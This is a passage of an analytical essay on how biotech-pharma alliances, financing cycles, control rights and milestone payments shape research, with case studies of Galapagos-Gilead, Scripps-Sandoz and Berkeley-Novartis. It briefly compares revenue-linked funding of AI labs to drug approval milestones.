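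*Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), an earlier version of the study, reported a narrower result on success. Alliances did poorly when they were signed while money was scarce and also gave the partner most of the control. A shortage of money could harm research whoever is in charge, but if the poor results are concentrated in alliances where the partner took control, scarcity alone is a less convincing explanation.

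The renegotiations fit Aghion and Tirole's argument that a lab can lose ownership just because it is short of cash. Once investors return, the lab can raise the money and buy back some of its rights. If partner control had been the best arrangement, the two companies would have had much less reason to change it when share prices rose. However, the lab might use its new bargaining power to get better terms even if they don't benefit the project.

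Lerner and Merges found no clear relationship between how many of the 25 rights went to the partner and either the amount that biotech firms had recently raised or their share prices. But partners received fewer of the five rights over trials, manufacturing and marketing after a quarter in which the industry had raised more money. A poor financing market may therefore weaken a lab's control over the later stages of development more than its control over research.

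### Harsh terms or weak projects?

A lab may run short of money because investors have noticed that its drug is weak. The lab then accepts harsh terms and the drug fails, but the drug would have failed under generous terms too. ALZA had run out of money, directed its research poorly and signed a harsh contract at the same time, so its history can't show which one caused the harm.

Comparing good and bad years for the whole industry removes part of this problem. In bad years, labs may even offer partners better projects, because a lab that can't sell shares has to offer its best drug along with the others instead of funding it itself.

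A master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides some evidence for this. In *The effects of licensing and equity financing cycles on pharmaceutical development*, Alspaugh found that drugs licensed when small companies were raising the least from investors moved more often from the second phase of clinical trials to the third, the last before approval. Labs may hold back their good drugs when money is easier to raise, or drug companies may be good judges of quality and pick the best drugs when labs have no alternative.

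If lean years do bring better drugs to partners, weak projects are a less likely explanation for the poor results that Lerner and colleagues found. But Alspaugh's finding that drugs from lean years did better is also hard to reconcile with those results. The two studies measured success differently, and Alspaugh's tests did not compare contracts by how much control the partner had. Lean years could bring in better drugs while strong partner control wastes some of them, but neither study tested that combination directly.

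Selection could also occur among labs in the same lean year. The labs with the best projects can presumably keep more rights, leaving the weakest labs to sign away the most. Partner-controlled alliances would then do poorly even if the partner's control did no harm. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a shortage of money leads American labs to give up some control, but weaker evidence that losing control makes their projects fail.

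Drug approval is a poor measure of how the lab's research priorities changed. If a partner closes a doubtful project, the alliance's success rate falls, even if closing it was the right decision. The rate may rise when a partner moves scientists from a basic question to a promising drug, although this changes what the lab studies.

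## Have partners redirected what laboratories work on?

The history of a lab's projects can sometimes show whether a partner changed its research, which approval rates can't. Three alliances left enough of a record to check: Gilead's with the Belgian biotech firm Galapagos, Sandoz's with the Scripps Research Institute in California, and Novartis's with a department of the University of California, Berkeley. All three partners sought rights to future discoveries. There is little sign that any of them ordered scientists to change subject. The clearest influence was at Galapagos, where Gilead's option complicated the purchase of new drugs after the firm's own had failed.

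These alliances attracted attention because they were unusually large or controversial, so they are a poor guide to how often partners change a lab's work.

### Galapagos and Gilead

In July 2019, Gilead, a Californian drug company, agreed to pay Galapagos $3.95 billion upfront and to buy another $1.1 billion of its shares (Gilead, 2019). In return, Gilead received rights outside Europe to nearly everything Galapagos was developing or would develop over the next ten years. For most programmes, Gilead had an option to acquire these rights, and the option could last up to three years longer if the drug was already in clinical trials. Galapagos had six drugs in trials at the time, more than 20 earlier programmes and over 500 scientists.

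Galapagos would pay for and run each programme until the end of Phase 2, the trial stage that usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works. Gilead could then license it for $150 million, after which the companies would share development costs equally and Galapagos would receive a royalty of 20–24%. Two of the most advanced drugs, for lung fibrosis and osteoarthritis, had separate terms.

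The contract, which Galapagos published with its *Form 6-K* (2019), left research on unlicensed programmes to Galapagos' discretion. The firm could stop any of them without breaching the agreement, though it had to tell Gilead and send it quarterly reports. For an unlicensed programme, the main task of the joint steering committee, which had equal numbers from each side, was to decide whether a trial and its data were complete enough for Gilead to choose whether to take a licence. The committee gained authority over the research plan and budget only after Gilead took one. The companies blacked out who had the final say in some disputes, so the lab's independence may have had limits that outsiders can't see.

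Galapagos's contractual position was almost the opposite of ALZA's under Ciba-Geigy. Gilead had already paid, so it couldn't threaten to cut off the money. It could still reward Galapagos for choosing projects it liked, since Galapagos would receive $150 million and a royalty for each one Gilead licensed.

The lab's main problem was its drugs. By January 2025, the products that had attracted Gilead to the deal had failed, according to BioSpace's *Almost 5 Years Into $5B Galapagos Partnership, Gilead Execs Start Over*. Gilead's chief executive, Daniel O'Day, said that many of the lab's lead targets "were not successful". A lab whose drugs fail has to find other work whoever funds it, so a later change of direction isn't in itself evidence of pressure from a partner.

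The first big change came from inside Galapagos. The firm had concentrated on small molecules, conventional chemical drugs often taken as pills. In 2022 its chief executive, Paul Stoffels, bought two companies and took the firm into cell therapy, which uses living cells as medicine. BioCentury's *Galapagos fails to find suitor, plans exit from cell therapies* (2025) describes the move as his attempt to diversify the business.

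Stoffels does not seem to have moved Galapagos into cell therapy to please Gilead, which had little need of Galapagos in that field. Gilead had bought the cell therapy company Kite in 2017 for nearly $12 billion. Galapagos planned to manufacture cells near hospitals to save time, but a Kite executive told reporters that Kite was already delivering its treatment in 14 days and had not adopted that approach. Galapagos made the move even though Gilead owned about a quarter of its shares and had the right to nominate two directors.

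Gilead's finance chief helped negotiate the next plan, in which Gilead had a much larger part. In January 2025, the companies proposed to divide Galapagos in two. The existing firm would keep cell therapy, and a new company, provisionally called SpinCo, would receive €2.45 billion to buy and develop other drugs. Galapagos would regain worldwide rights to its pipeline in return for single-digit royalties to Gilead on certain products (Galapagos 2025). It also planned to discontinue its small-molecule programmes and offer them to other companies, according to BioSpace's *Galapagos to Spin Out Innovative Medicines*. Gilead would thus have given up rights to work it didn't need, but its 2019 option would have continued to apply to SpinCo, which would hold most of the money.

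Galapagos abandoned the split a few months later, after a change of chief executive, and put the cell therapy business up for sale. It received no viable offers, according to BioSpace's *Galapagos Exits Cell Therapy, Cuts 365 Employees*. In January 2026, Galapagos (2026) announced that its board had decided to wind the business down. The planned return of rights appears to have been dropped along with the split, since the 2019 agreement still restricted how Galapagos could spend its money in 2026.

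By then, Gilead's option mattered most for drugs that Galapagos might buy, because the contract could extend it to acquired programmes. Suppose, with invented figures, that Galapagos buys a drug for $600 million and spends $100 million testing it. If the drug fails, Galapagos loses all $700 million. If it succeeds and the rights outside Europe are worth $2 billion, Gilead can take those rights on the standard terms for $150 million, a royalty and half of the later costs. Galapagos would bear all of the early risk but share much of the gain, which makes many purchases unattractive.

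Gilead and Galapagos both seem to have recognized the difficulty. According to Galapagos, when they proposed the split, Gilead promised to negotiate in good faith over changes to how its option would apply to SpinCo's future purchases. So Gilead had a say in practice in which large purchases made sense, even though the contract gave it no right to choose the lab's projects.

The first large purchase after the failed split was joint. In June 2026, Gilead completed its acquisition of Ouro Medicines, a developer of drugs for autoimmune diseases, for $1.675 billion and up to $500 million in milestone payments. Galapagos, now called Lakefront Biotherapeutics, is paying half. It took over nearly all of Ouro's staff and runs the early trials of Ouro's main drug, gamgertamig. Gilead will run the later trials and has the sole right to sell the drug everywhere except Greater China, paying Lakefront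 a royalty of 20–23% (Gilead, 2026). Under the 2019 terms, Galapagos would at least have kept the right to sell it in Europe.

As part of the deal, Gilead released at least $500 million of Lakefront's cash from the 2019 agreement. Galapagos (2026) had said in March that it could use this money to buy, start or develop research programmes independently of Gilead. Up to $150 million of it may go on share buybacks and similar payments to shareholders, which could leave as little as $350 million for research. Lakefront expected to end the year with about €2 billion, so the option presumably still covers what it does with most of its cash.

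The best evidence in the case that commercialization rights affected a lab's agenda is that Galapagos, with billions in the bank, needed Gilead's agreement before it could put $500 million into research on its own terms. Gilead's shareholding may have helped it in the negotiations, and Ouro may have been a good choice anyway, since Galapagos had been in contact with it for a year. A similar company funded only by shareholders would probably also have looked for drugs elsewhere after its own had failed, but it could have bought one without renegotiating a licence and would not already have committed to letting Gilead sell it.

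Lakefront's latest decision, to drop the drug candidate GLPG3667, is easier to explain without Gilead. Lakefront dropped the candidate, which came from its old pipeline, in November 2026 after studying the competition and market and talking to possible partners (Lakefront Biotherapeutics, 2026). It is continuing three early programmes that came from Ouro. Gilead can join each for $75 million once there is evidence from patients, and would then take half the profits.

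### Scripps and Sandoz

The non-profit institute Scripps received more than 75% of its research funding from the US government, about $90 million a year, according to the Roanoke Times. In December 1992, the Swiss drug company Sandoz announced that it would give Scripps $300 million over ten years, starting in 1997. In return, Sandoz would get the right of first refusal, so Scripps would have to offer it any discoveries before anyone else. The money would support ongoing basic research as well as joint projects (*Scripps Signs $300-Million Agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 1992).

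Sandoz would have paid a third as much each year as the government did, and received first rights to everything. Ron Wyden, the Democratic congressman who held a hearing on the deal in June 1993, objected mainly to these terms. He said there that such arrangements could devastate small companies that depended on new technology. Bernadine Healy, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, feared that a few companies, many of them foreign, could secure exclusive access to the country's major research universities.

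Healy also described terms that would have affected the research directly. According to BioWorld, she testified that Sandoz could move projects from Scripps to its own laboratories and then forbid the Scripps researchers involved from continuing them. She said Sandoz could also withdraw if it disliked the institute's choice of chief executive. BioWorld also reported that Ernest Beutler, who chaired a department at Scripps, denied most of what Healy had said about the contract.

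If Healy read the contract correctly, it went further than ordinary exclusivity. A first right to license a finished discovery lets scientists carry on with the next experiment, while a right to remove the project lets the company end their work on it, even if public money paid for that work. Sandoz may have asked for this power, but criticism led to a new agreement before it had a chance to use it, so we can't tell from this episode what it would have done.

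Scripps announced the revised terms in May 1994. The funding figures come from Pink Sheet's *Scripps/Sandoz Finalized $100 Mil. Agreement Slated to Take Effect in 1997*.

| | Original agreement | Revised agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 5 years, with an option for 5 more |
| General research funding | $18 million a year | $13 million a year |
| Funding for specific research | $12 million a year | $7 million a year |
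| Total | $300 million | $100 million |

Sandoz's funding for specific research at Scripps fell by 42% and its general funding by 28%, so general funding rose from 60% to 65% of the total. General funding gives a lab more choice over what it studies, but Scripps also had $10 million a year less to spend. Any resulting cut in basic research would have come from the smaller payment, not from Sandoz's remaining rights.

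Wyden had also asked the NIH to collect information on its 103 largest grant recipients' agreements with companies, according to BioCentury's *Read-out on NIH deal inquiry* (1993). In its 1994 guidance, *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements*, the NIH told the institutions it funded to protect academic freedom and make sure that agreements with companies did not delay the publication of results.

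Before its deal with Sandoz, Scripps had a $116 million agreement with Johnson & Johnson that had attracted little notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scripps’ Latest Deal Sparks Debate* (1993). The lack of notice might mean that Johnson & Johnson left the scientists alone, or only that nobody in Congress had examined the agreement.

### Berkeley and Novartis

Sandoz merged with Ciba-Geigy in 1996 to form Novartis, which soon made its own agreement with a publicly funded laboratory. Eaton (2004), in *Novartis*, describes how the University of California, Berkeley, itself launched an auction in April 1998 to find a company that would support its research on plant genes. Novartis had just created an institute with instructions to start a basic research programme in the same field.

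Under the agreement, signed that November, the department of plant and microbial biology received $5 million a year for five years. Novartis received the first right to negotiate for licences to 30–40% of the discoveries, according to California Healthline's *Novartis*. *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage* (Rudy et al., 2006) calls it a right of first refusal. A right of first refusal can be stronger, because a university that only has to negotiate first can turn to another company if the talks fail.

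Rudy et al. also explain that the percentage of the department's patents available to Novartis matched the percentage of research funding it provided. If the department spent $15 million a year on research, Novartis's $5 million would give it access to a third of the patents. These could include inventions funded entirely by public grants, unless the other funder had ruled this out. By contrast, the proposed Scripps deal would have given Sandoz first rights to all of the discoveries for a minority of the funding.

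Novartis also had two of the five seats on the committee that chose which projects to fund. An aide to a state senator told the Daily Bruin (2000) that the company was very unlikely to support research that questioned its genetically engineered products. Two votes can't block a project that all three university members support, but they could decide the outcome when those members disagree. A scientist who expects two votes against a proposal may also not submit it.

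Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, led a two-year external review of the agreement, published in August 2004. It found few direct effects. Gutierrez and Altieri (2004), two critics of the deal, acknowledged in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report* the review's conclusion that the effects on the university had been "minimal", but noted that this did not rule out effects on the department's college. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, in a story reproduced by IPBiz (2004), reported that the deal had done no harm but that the reviewers advised against similar ones.

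The commercial results were just as modest. *Biotech deal still clouds tenure* (2005), an article republished by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reports that the review found "few or no benefits" in patent rights or income for either side. The money did allow the department to double its graduate programme. If Novartis had been steering the scientists towards products, one would expect more patents, although five years is a short time to turn plant genetics into something a company can sell.

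Another worry was that Novartis could review work by graduate students and junior researchers before publication. The university hadn't consulted the students about this, and many of them resented it. But while the agreement was still running, Kreeger reported in *University Bargains with Students' Rights* that many students also said Novartis had neither interfered with publication nor slowed their work. Students are less likely to know about a project that a professor decided not to propose than to notice a delay to a paper.

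The review did find an effect on one scientist's career. In late 2003, Berkeley denied tenure to Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist who had criticized the agreement. The reviewers had "little doubt" that the Novartis relationship played a part, according to GMWatch's *Berkeley-Novartis deal gets thumbs down from peer reviewers* (2004). They took no position on whether he deserved tenure, and the university later reversed its decision.

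This matters for research direction because a university that loses a scientist also loses the research that scientist would have pursued there. Colleagues who value the money, or who are tired of the argument, may bring about such a loss without any instruction from the partner. According to AANS Neurosurgeon's *Information Influence Innovation*, Busch said in a radio interview that the subtle influences of industry funding are hard to establish.

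### Surveys of company-funded scientists

Subtle influences are easier to detect in a survey of thousands of scientists than in a study of one department. *Participation of Life-Science Faculty in Research Relationships with Industry* (Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, 1996) analysed answers from 2,052 academics at 50 US universities, a response rate of about 65%. About 28% of the respondents had research funding from companies.

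Among the company-funded scientists, 35% said they had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing their topics, compared with 14% of the others. They were also about three times as likely to say their work had produced trade secrets (14.5% against 4.7%). On average, they published more papers than colleagues without company funding, but those who got more than two-thirds of their research funding from industry published less than those who got a smaller share.

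The difference in topics is large, but it probably overstates the effect of the funding, because companies look for scientists who already work on something useful to them, as Novartis did when it chose a department of plant biology. The survey also covered funding of every kind, so its results can't distinguish companies that held commercialization rights from those that simply made grants. Still, selection probably doesn't account for all of the difference, since the scientists were asked about their own reasons for choosing a topic.

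Blumenthal and colleagues also used the survey to study delays, in *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997). About one scientist in five had held back results for more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The odds were about a third higher among those with research ties to a company, after adjustment for other characteristics. They were about three times as high among those commercializing their own university research. A scientist's own stake in a product may therefore be a stronger reason for secrecy than a partner's money.

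### What happened to basic research

At Berkeley, the partner wanted the kind of research the scientists were already doing. Novartis's new institute had the task of starting basic research on plant genes, and the company hoped to learn from the department's work as well as license its patents. It had little to gain by pushing the professors towards finished products. The lack of a visible effect is good news about that agreement, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a partner needs a product soon and the scientists would rather study something else.

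Both academic labs also had other sources of funding. Judging by its percentage of the discoveries, Novartis supplied 30–40% of the department's research money, and Scripps relied much more on the government than on Sandoz. A scientist whose project didn't interest the company could apply for a public grant instead. Biotech firms rarely have that choice, so it is risky to assume that a partner with similar rights would leave their basic research alone.

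Galapagos lost much more of its early research than either academic lab is known to have lost. In 2019, Gilead praised its platform for discovering new drug targets, the molecules a drug might act on. Lakefront now looks mainly for medicines that already have evidence from patients, and its three early programmes came from another company. Yet Galapagos had wide formal control over its discovery work and enough cash to pay for it. Failed drugs and an unsuccessful move into cell therapy explain most of this loss of research. Gilead's option probably made it harder for Galapagos to rebuild by buying promising early projects, because Galapagos would have had to pay for the riskiest years of research before Gilead decided whether it wanted the result.

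## Do milestone payments distort research decisions?

Milestone payments can lead a lab to run a trial that isn't worth its cost, especially if the partner pays when the trial starts rather than when it succeeds. It is hard to say how often this happens, because companies rarely publish the payment terms of their alliances. The closest evidence comes from drug companies that reward their own managers for moving projects forward.

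### What milestone payments are for

A partner that pays everything upfront loses the full amount if the drug fails. With milestone payments, it pays more only as the drug gets closer to the market, so the lab carries part of the risk. A biotech firm with two or three drugs and little cash can't carry much of it, which is one reason contracts usually combine some money upfront with larger sums later.

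Milestones also help when the two sides disagree about a drug's chances. Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve (2008), in *Milestone Payments or Royalties?*, modelled this problem after Phytopharm, a British company, faced it in a licence negotiation. Suppose the lab thinks its drug has a 40% chance of success and the partner thinks 20%. By the partner's estimate, a promise to pay $50 million on success costs $10 million on average. The lab values the same promise at $20 million, so it should prefer the promise to $10 million in cash, unless it badly needs the money or can't tolerate the risk. If the lab is less confident than its partner, it should take the cash.

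The lab's choice of payment is therefore some indication of its confidence. Crama and colleagues cite a 1990 model by Gallini and Wright in which the owner of a good innovation accepts part of its payment in royalties, while the owner of a bad one demands a fixed fee. The choice is a weaker signal if the lab is short of money. ALZA had two weeks' cash left and would have needed money upfront however good its technology was.

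### How much of the money arrives

Partners pay little of a drug licensing deal's announced value at signing. Upfront cash made up 6% of the $166.7 billion in deals announced in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026). The share was 13% in 2019 and 7% in each year from 2023 to 2025.

The upfront share is even lower in early-stage deals. In those that the law firm Goodwin (2026) tracked in 2025, upfront payments made up 3.7% of the total, development milestones 33% and sales milestones 64%. At the median deal size of $470 million, that would be about $17 million at signing, $155 million for progress in development and $300 million for reaching sales targets.

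Most of the promised milestone money is probably never paid. The best figures come from company acquisitions, where buyers often promise sellers similar payments. SRS Acquiom, a US firm that represents sellers after such deals, counted 609 biopharma milestones that had come due by mid-2025. The acquired companies had achieved 22% of them and missed 73%, and the rest were still pending, according to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*. Between 2017 and 2021, the success rate was about a third.

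By value, buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due, or 19%. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* gives a lower figure, which also covers medical devices and diagnostics. That figure counts payments that aren't due yet, so it exaggerates how often milestones fail. Neither figure measures licences directly. After an acquisition, the buyer owns the lab and decides how hard to pursue each milestone, whereas in an alliance the lab can still push for the work or complain.

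### Paying for a start or for a success

Suppose a trial would cost a lab $20 million and has a 10% chance of a success worth $100 million to the lab. The expected value of the result is $10 million, so the lab would lose $10 million on average and should not run the trial. Now suppose the partner has promised a $30 million milestone payment.

| When the partner pays the $30 million | Lab's average gain or loss from the trial | Chance of success at which the lab breaks even |
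|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$10 million | 20% |
| When the trial starts | +$20 million | None needed |
| Only if the trial succeeds | −$7 million | About 15% |

If the partner pays at the start, the lab profits even from a trial that is certain to fail. If it instead pays only on success, the lab has a 10% chance of receiving $130 million, which is worth $13 million on average and doesn't cover the cost of the trial. To persuade the lab to run the trial, a success payment would have to exceed $100 million, while a payment for starting would only have to exceed $10 million.

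Going ahead can still be the right decision, because the partner also gains from a success. If success would be worth another $150 million to the partner, the trial is worth $25 million on average to the two together and costs $20 million. A $12 million payment for starting the trial would then leave both better off. But if success is worth only $50 million to the partner, the two together lose $5 million on average, whoever pays for the trial.

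A sensible partner can end up paying for the start of a trial like that because the companies fix the payment when they sign the deal, often years earlier, when the drug may have looked much better. When the data disappoint, the lab may know more about them than the partner does, and it has $30 million to gain by staying optimistic.

A payment for starting a trial can make a lab too keen to start one, especially when the lab both pays for the trial and decides whether to run it. More often, the partner does both, and the payment can then make the partner too reluctant. For example, if a $20 million trial has a 25% chance of a success worth $100 million to the partner, the partner expects to gain $5 million. If it must also pay the lab $10 million to begin, it expects to lose $5 million and drops the drug.

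Galapagos paid for its own early trials, but it earned nothing from Gilead just by starting one.

Early payments also have more influence than their size suggests. The invented diabetes alliance promised $5 million at the start of the first trial, $15 million at the start of the last and $35 million on approval. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites industry figures for 2011 to 2020 which imply that a drug entering its first trial has, on average, about a 15% chance of reaching the last stage of trials and an 8% chance of approval. At those odds, the two later payments are worth about $5 million to a lab that is about to begin the first trial, the same amount it would receive immediately for starting that trial.

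### Milestones compared with royalties

A royalty can distort a different decision, namely how much the partner invests in selling the drug. If $1 million of extra marketing would bring in $1.05 million, a partner that keeps all the income will spend the money. With an 8% royalty, it would keep only $966,000, so it won't. A fixed payment on success doesn't grow with sales, and Crama and colleagues show that it doesn't reduce the partner's incentive to invest.

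They still find royalties useful because the lab often can't tell how highly the partner values the drug, and a royalty gives the lab a share if sales are high. The lab can also offer a choice between a large fixed payment with a low royalty and a small fixed payment with a high one. A partner that privately expects high sales will tend to choose the low royalty, which reveals that expectation to the lab.

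In their model, the partner pays the milestone on success. Once the partner has signed, it goes through with the research, and neither side can stop after seeing early results. The advantage they find for milestones therefore doesn't extend to payments for starting a trial.

### Rewarding managers for moving drugs forward

Many large drug companies pay their own executives for research progress. They set annual goals, such as moving a certain number of drugs into the next stage of trials, and tie bonuses or share awards to them. Da Rin and colleagues collected the pay policies of 42 large companies and found that the proportion with such schemes rose from about 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. In companies that had them, research goals determined about a quarter of executives' variable pay.

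They then compared 3,802 drug projects between 2006 and 2020, some invented by the companies themselves and others licensed from outside. They expected problems in Phase 2, where a team may already suspect that its drug is weak but won't be blamed if it fails, since most drugs fail at that stage.

The results fit this prediction. At companies that rewarded progress, internal projects did worse in Phase 2 relative to licensed ones, even after adjustment for the disease, the type of molecule and the company. They did not do relatively worse in Phase 1 or Phase 3. The Phase 2 gap showed no clear trend before companies introduced the rewards, but it widened afterwards. This makes it less likely that companies introduced the rewards because their drugs were already failing. These companies also came to hold more internal projects, about one more after four years and two more after nine, against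 a median of six per company.

Some people in the industry had noticed the problem. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca found that 5 of the 28 drugs that failed in Phase 2 for lack of effect had entered that phase on weak evidence, and suggested that yearly targets for the number of projects may have been one cause.

The lower success rate more plausibly came from managers letting weak drugs through than from a decision to test more long shots, given the rise in the number of projects and the companies' own accounts. Testing more long shots wouldn't necessarily have been a waste, because those drugs would be very valuable if they worked.

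It is less clear what this means for labs, because the managers in the study worked for companies that controlled the trials and were rewarded by their employers. Paying a lab for starting a trial creates a similar temptation. Da Rin and colleagues note that milestones give the original developer a reason to push for the next phase, yet they found no comparable drop in success for licensed drugs. They suggest that companies examine a drug more closely before licensing it, and that having to pay for a milestone discourages them from advancing a weak one. If so, the partner's reluctance to pay may offset the lab's incentive to push ahead, but Da Rin and colleagues didn't compare contracts with different milestones.

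### Drugs licensed in a hurry

A partner may also take on a lab's project because one of its own has failed. In December 2006, Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib failed in Phase 3, and Pfizer's chief executive promised to put more effort into licensing. Five months later, the company announced a licence for another cardiovascular drug. In *Rushed Innovation*, Hermosilla (2021) asked whether large drug companies often react like this and what happens to the drugs they license.

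He followed 20 of the largest companies through about 400 Phase 3 failures up to 2015. He had no records of how carefully they negotiated, so he inferred haste from the dates. Finding a drug, checking the science and agreeing a contract usually take most of a year or longer, so a company that signs within a year of a failure has probably hurried. Companies with more drugs in late trials have more failures and also license more, so he adjusted for each company's risk of failure. The exact timing of a failure is close to random, which makes the comparison more convincing.

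Hermosilla (2020) reports in *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* that licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure. Drugs that companies licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs they licensed in normal conditions.

An earlier version of the study, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (Hermosilla, 2018), gives failure rates for each stage of development. When there was no recent Phase 3 failure before the licence, the drug moved on after 42% of completed stages, and in the other 58% the company dropped it or the agreement ended. A recent failure lowered the chance of moving on by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the method, which raises the 58% to about 62–70%. The smallest estimates were imprecise, and only about a third of the individual estimates were statistically significant.

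Hermosilla tested two explanations: that companies in a hurry bought drugs based on science they didn't understand, and that hasty contracts led to quarrels. Hurried licences were about as likely as others to use only technologies that the company had worked with before (60% versus 61%), which doesn't support the first explanation. Among projects that ended, the agreement had broken down before the drug's fate was known in 12% of hurried cases and 6% of others. That supports the second explanation, though such breakdowns were too rare to account for all of the difference.

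None of this shows that milestone payments have an effect. Hermosilla left payment terms out of the analysis because the data seldom included them, and the pressure he measured was on the partner, which needed to fill a gap in its pipeline. Milestones could still lower the financial cost of hurrying. Hermosilla (2020) points out in *The Impact of Accelerated Drug Development* that most payment for a licence depends on results, so a drug that fails quickly costs the buyer less. Testing this would require comparing hurried deals that had large upfront payments with hurried deals that had small ones.

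### Why a drug milestone partly rewards safety

A lab that cares only about its milestone payments still has a reason to study whether its drug is safe. Before the first trial in people, it needs animal tests of the drug's toxicity. Phase 1 then tests safety in a small group, and Phase 3 tests both safety and benefit in a much larger one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews all this evidence before anyone may sell the drug. In the diabetes alliance, the lab receives the $35 million milestone payment only if the FDA, which has no share in the sales, approves the drug.

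A payment on approval rewards the lab only for what the regulator can check. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including a case. The payment gives the lab no reason to keep looking for that side effect after approval.

Revenue milestones depend only on sales. Drug contracts contain many of them, as Goodwin's figures show, but a drug must win approval, which includes a safety review, before it can earn anything. Where a company can sell a product without approval, it can meet a revenue target without first passing a safety review. This matters for AI because Google and Amazon have made part of their funding of Anthropic conditional.

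Suppose an AI lab will receive $30 million if its sales reach a certain level by December. Six weeks of testing whether its new model could help someone build a weapon would delay the launch and cut the chance of reaching the target from 60% to 40%. The delay would reduce the lab's expected payment by $6 million, and the lab would also have to pay for the tests. If the payment depended instead on approval from a regulator that required those tests, the lab could not receive the $30 million without doing them.

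## Why do partners abandon research, and is it usually a mistake?

In May 1992, the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to fund Repligen, a biotech firm in Massachusetts, to develop an antibody against inflammation. The antibody blocks a protein on white blood cells that can damage healthy tissue when blood flow returns, for instance after a heart attack. The project was at a very early stage when the alliance began, but it reached its first trial in people in thirteen months, according to Lerner and Merges. People tolerated the drug well in early trials, and the companies went on to test it in patients having heart and aortic surgery. In June 1995, they extended the alliance to November 1996 so that Lilly could take over manufacturing and development, but Lilly cancelled it three months after agreeing to the extension.

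Repligen's *Form 10-Q* (1996) gives Lilly's explanation that it was moving resources to other research priorities after reviewing its projects. According to BioCentury's *Here today, gone tomorrow* (1995), Repligen's finance chief, Avery Catlin, was surprised because Lilly had reviewed the programme a few months earlier. Repligen had negotiated a great deal of control over the drug's development, but this didn't oblige Lilly to keep paying.

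Lilly returned the rights. Catlin told BioWorld that the programme was coming back "no strings attached" after Lilly had invested $30 million in it. According to Repligen's *Form 10-K* (1996), the company finished enrolling patients in both surgical trials and believed the data justified continuing. But by June 1996 it had only about 15 employees and was looking for someone else to fund the programme.

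It is hard to say whether Lilly made a mistake. Repligen needed a new partner, so it had good reason to speak well of the drug. Lilly may have seen something discouraging in the early data, or it may have had better projects. It may also have lost confidence in Repligen, whose planned merger collapsed in July, but that would be an odd reason to stop just as Lilly was about to take over the work.

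### Stated reasons

Partners drop projects because the results are bad, their priorities have changed, the project would compete with one of their own products, or they have run out of money. Repligen, for example, dropped its own AIDS vaccine projects for lack of funding, according to The Pharma Letter's *Repligen halts AIDS vaccine program*. It also gave up on a blood protein it still thought promising, because finishing the work would have cost more than $50 million.

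Repligen and an earlier partner, Merck, had been developing an antibody against AIDS. They dissolved the alliance only days after presenting promising results from a chimpanzee, and Merck announced a $13 million agreement with another firm, MedImmune, to develop similar treatments (BioWorld). Merck had found another version of the same idea, though not in a product it already sold.

The reasons are difficult to separate in practice. Disappointing data lower a project's priority, and a company that is short of money has to rank projects it would otherwise have continued. "Changed priorities" is also the least embarrassing explanation for both sides, because the lab doesn't have to announce that its drug looks weak and the partner avoids questions about whether it was protecting a product of its own.

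Companies also don't announce most terminations. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. Its database recorded only 14% as ever terminated, although earlier research implies that companies discontinue more than 80% of drugs. If both figures are right, fewer than one in five terminations is on record, and a count of stated reasons would miss the rest.

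The drug database used in *How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the recorded reasons for stopping a project into pipeline priority, lack of efficacy, lack of funding and "other". It has no category for overlap with a company's own product, and few companies would volunteer that reason. Researchers therefore have to infer that motive from which projects stop.

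### Overlap with the partner's own product

Cunningham and colleagues studied company acquisitions. They counted a drug as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. For example, two blood pressure pills overlap if they block the same channel in cells. About 22% of the projects went through an acquisition, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped with one of the buyer's.

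After an acquisition, drug projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development if the buyer had a competing drug than if it didn't. The two groups had looked alike before the purchase. Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately and permanently, so the buyers weren't just working more slowly.

The pattern was concentrated in markets where few drugs competed and the buyer's patent still had a long time to run, because buyers there had the most to lose from a new rival. A company whose patent is about to expire gains little by stopping a rival, since it will soon lose sales to cheap copies anyway. Purchases of overlapping firms also clustered just below the price at which US companies had to notify the competition authorities, and the projects in those deals ended especially often.

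More innocent explanations don't seem to account for this result. It held for firms with only one drug, so it can't be due only to buyers keeping the best of several projects. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they didn't become more productive there, which suggests that buyers weren't mainly after the scientists. Buyers also didn't seem to be picking up failing firms cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that 5.3–7.4% of acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end the project.

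These are purchases of whole companies, and a partner with a licence is in a different position, mainly because it may have to give the rights back. In an invented example, a lab's drug needs a trial that costs 30 and has a 50% chance of success. A successful drug would earn 100, but 80 of that would come from patients who now take a drug the partner sells. An independent owner would expect to make 50 − 30 = 20 and would run the trial. The partner's position looks like this:

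| What the partner does | Average gain or loss to the partner |
|---|---|
| Runs the trial and sells the drug if it works | −20 |
| Keeps the rights and does nothing | 0 |
| Returns the rights, and another company runs the trial | −40 |
| Returns the rights, and nobody can pay for the trial | 0 |

(The figures leave out any royalty owed to the lab.)

If the partner can keep the rights, it does best by shelving the project. If it must return the rights to a dropped project and expects the lab to find another backer, it would rather run the trial at a loss than compete against the new drug. The overlap with its own products would then be a reason to continue. But if the lab is nearly out of money, the partner can return the rights with little risk of facing that competition.

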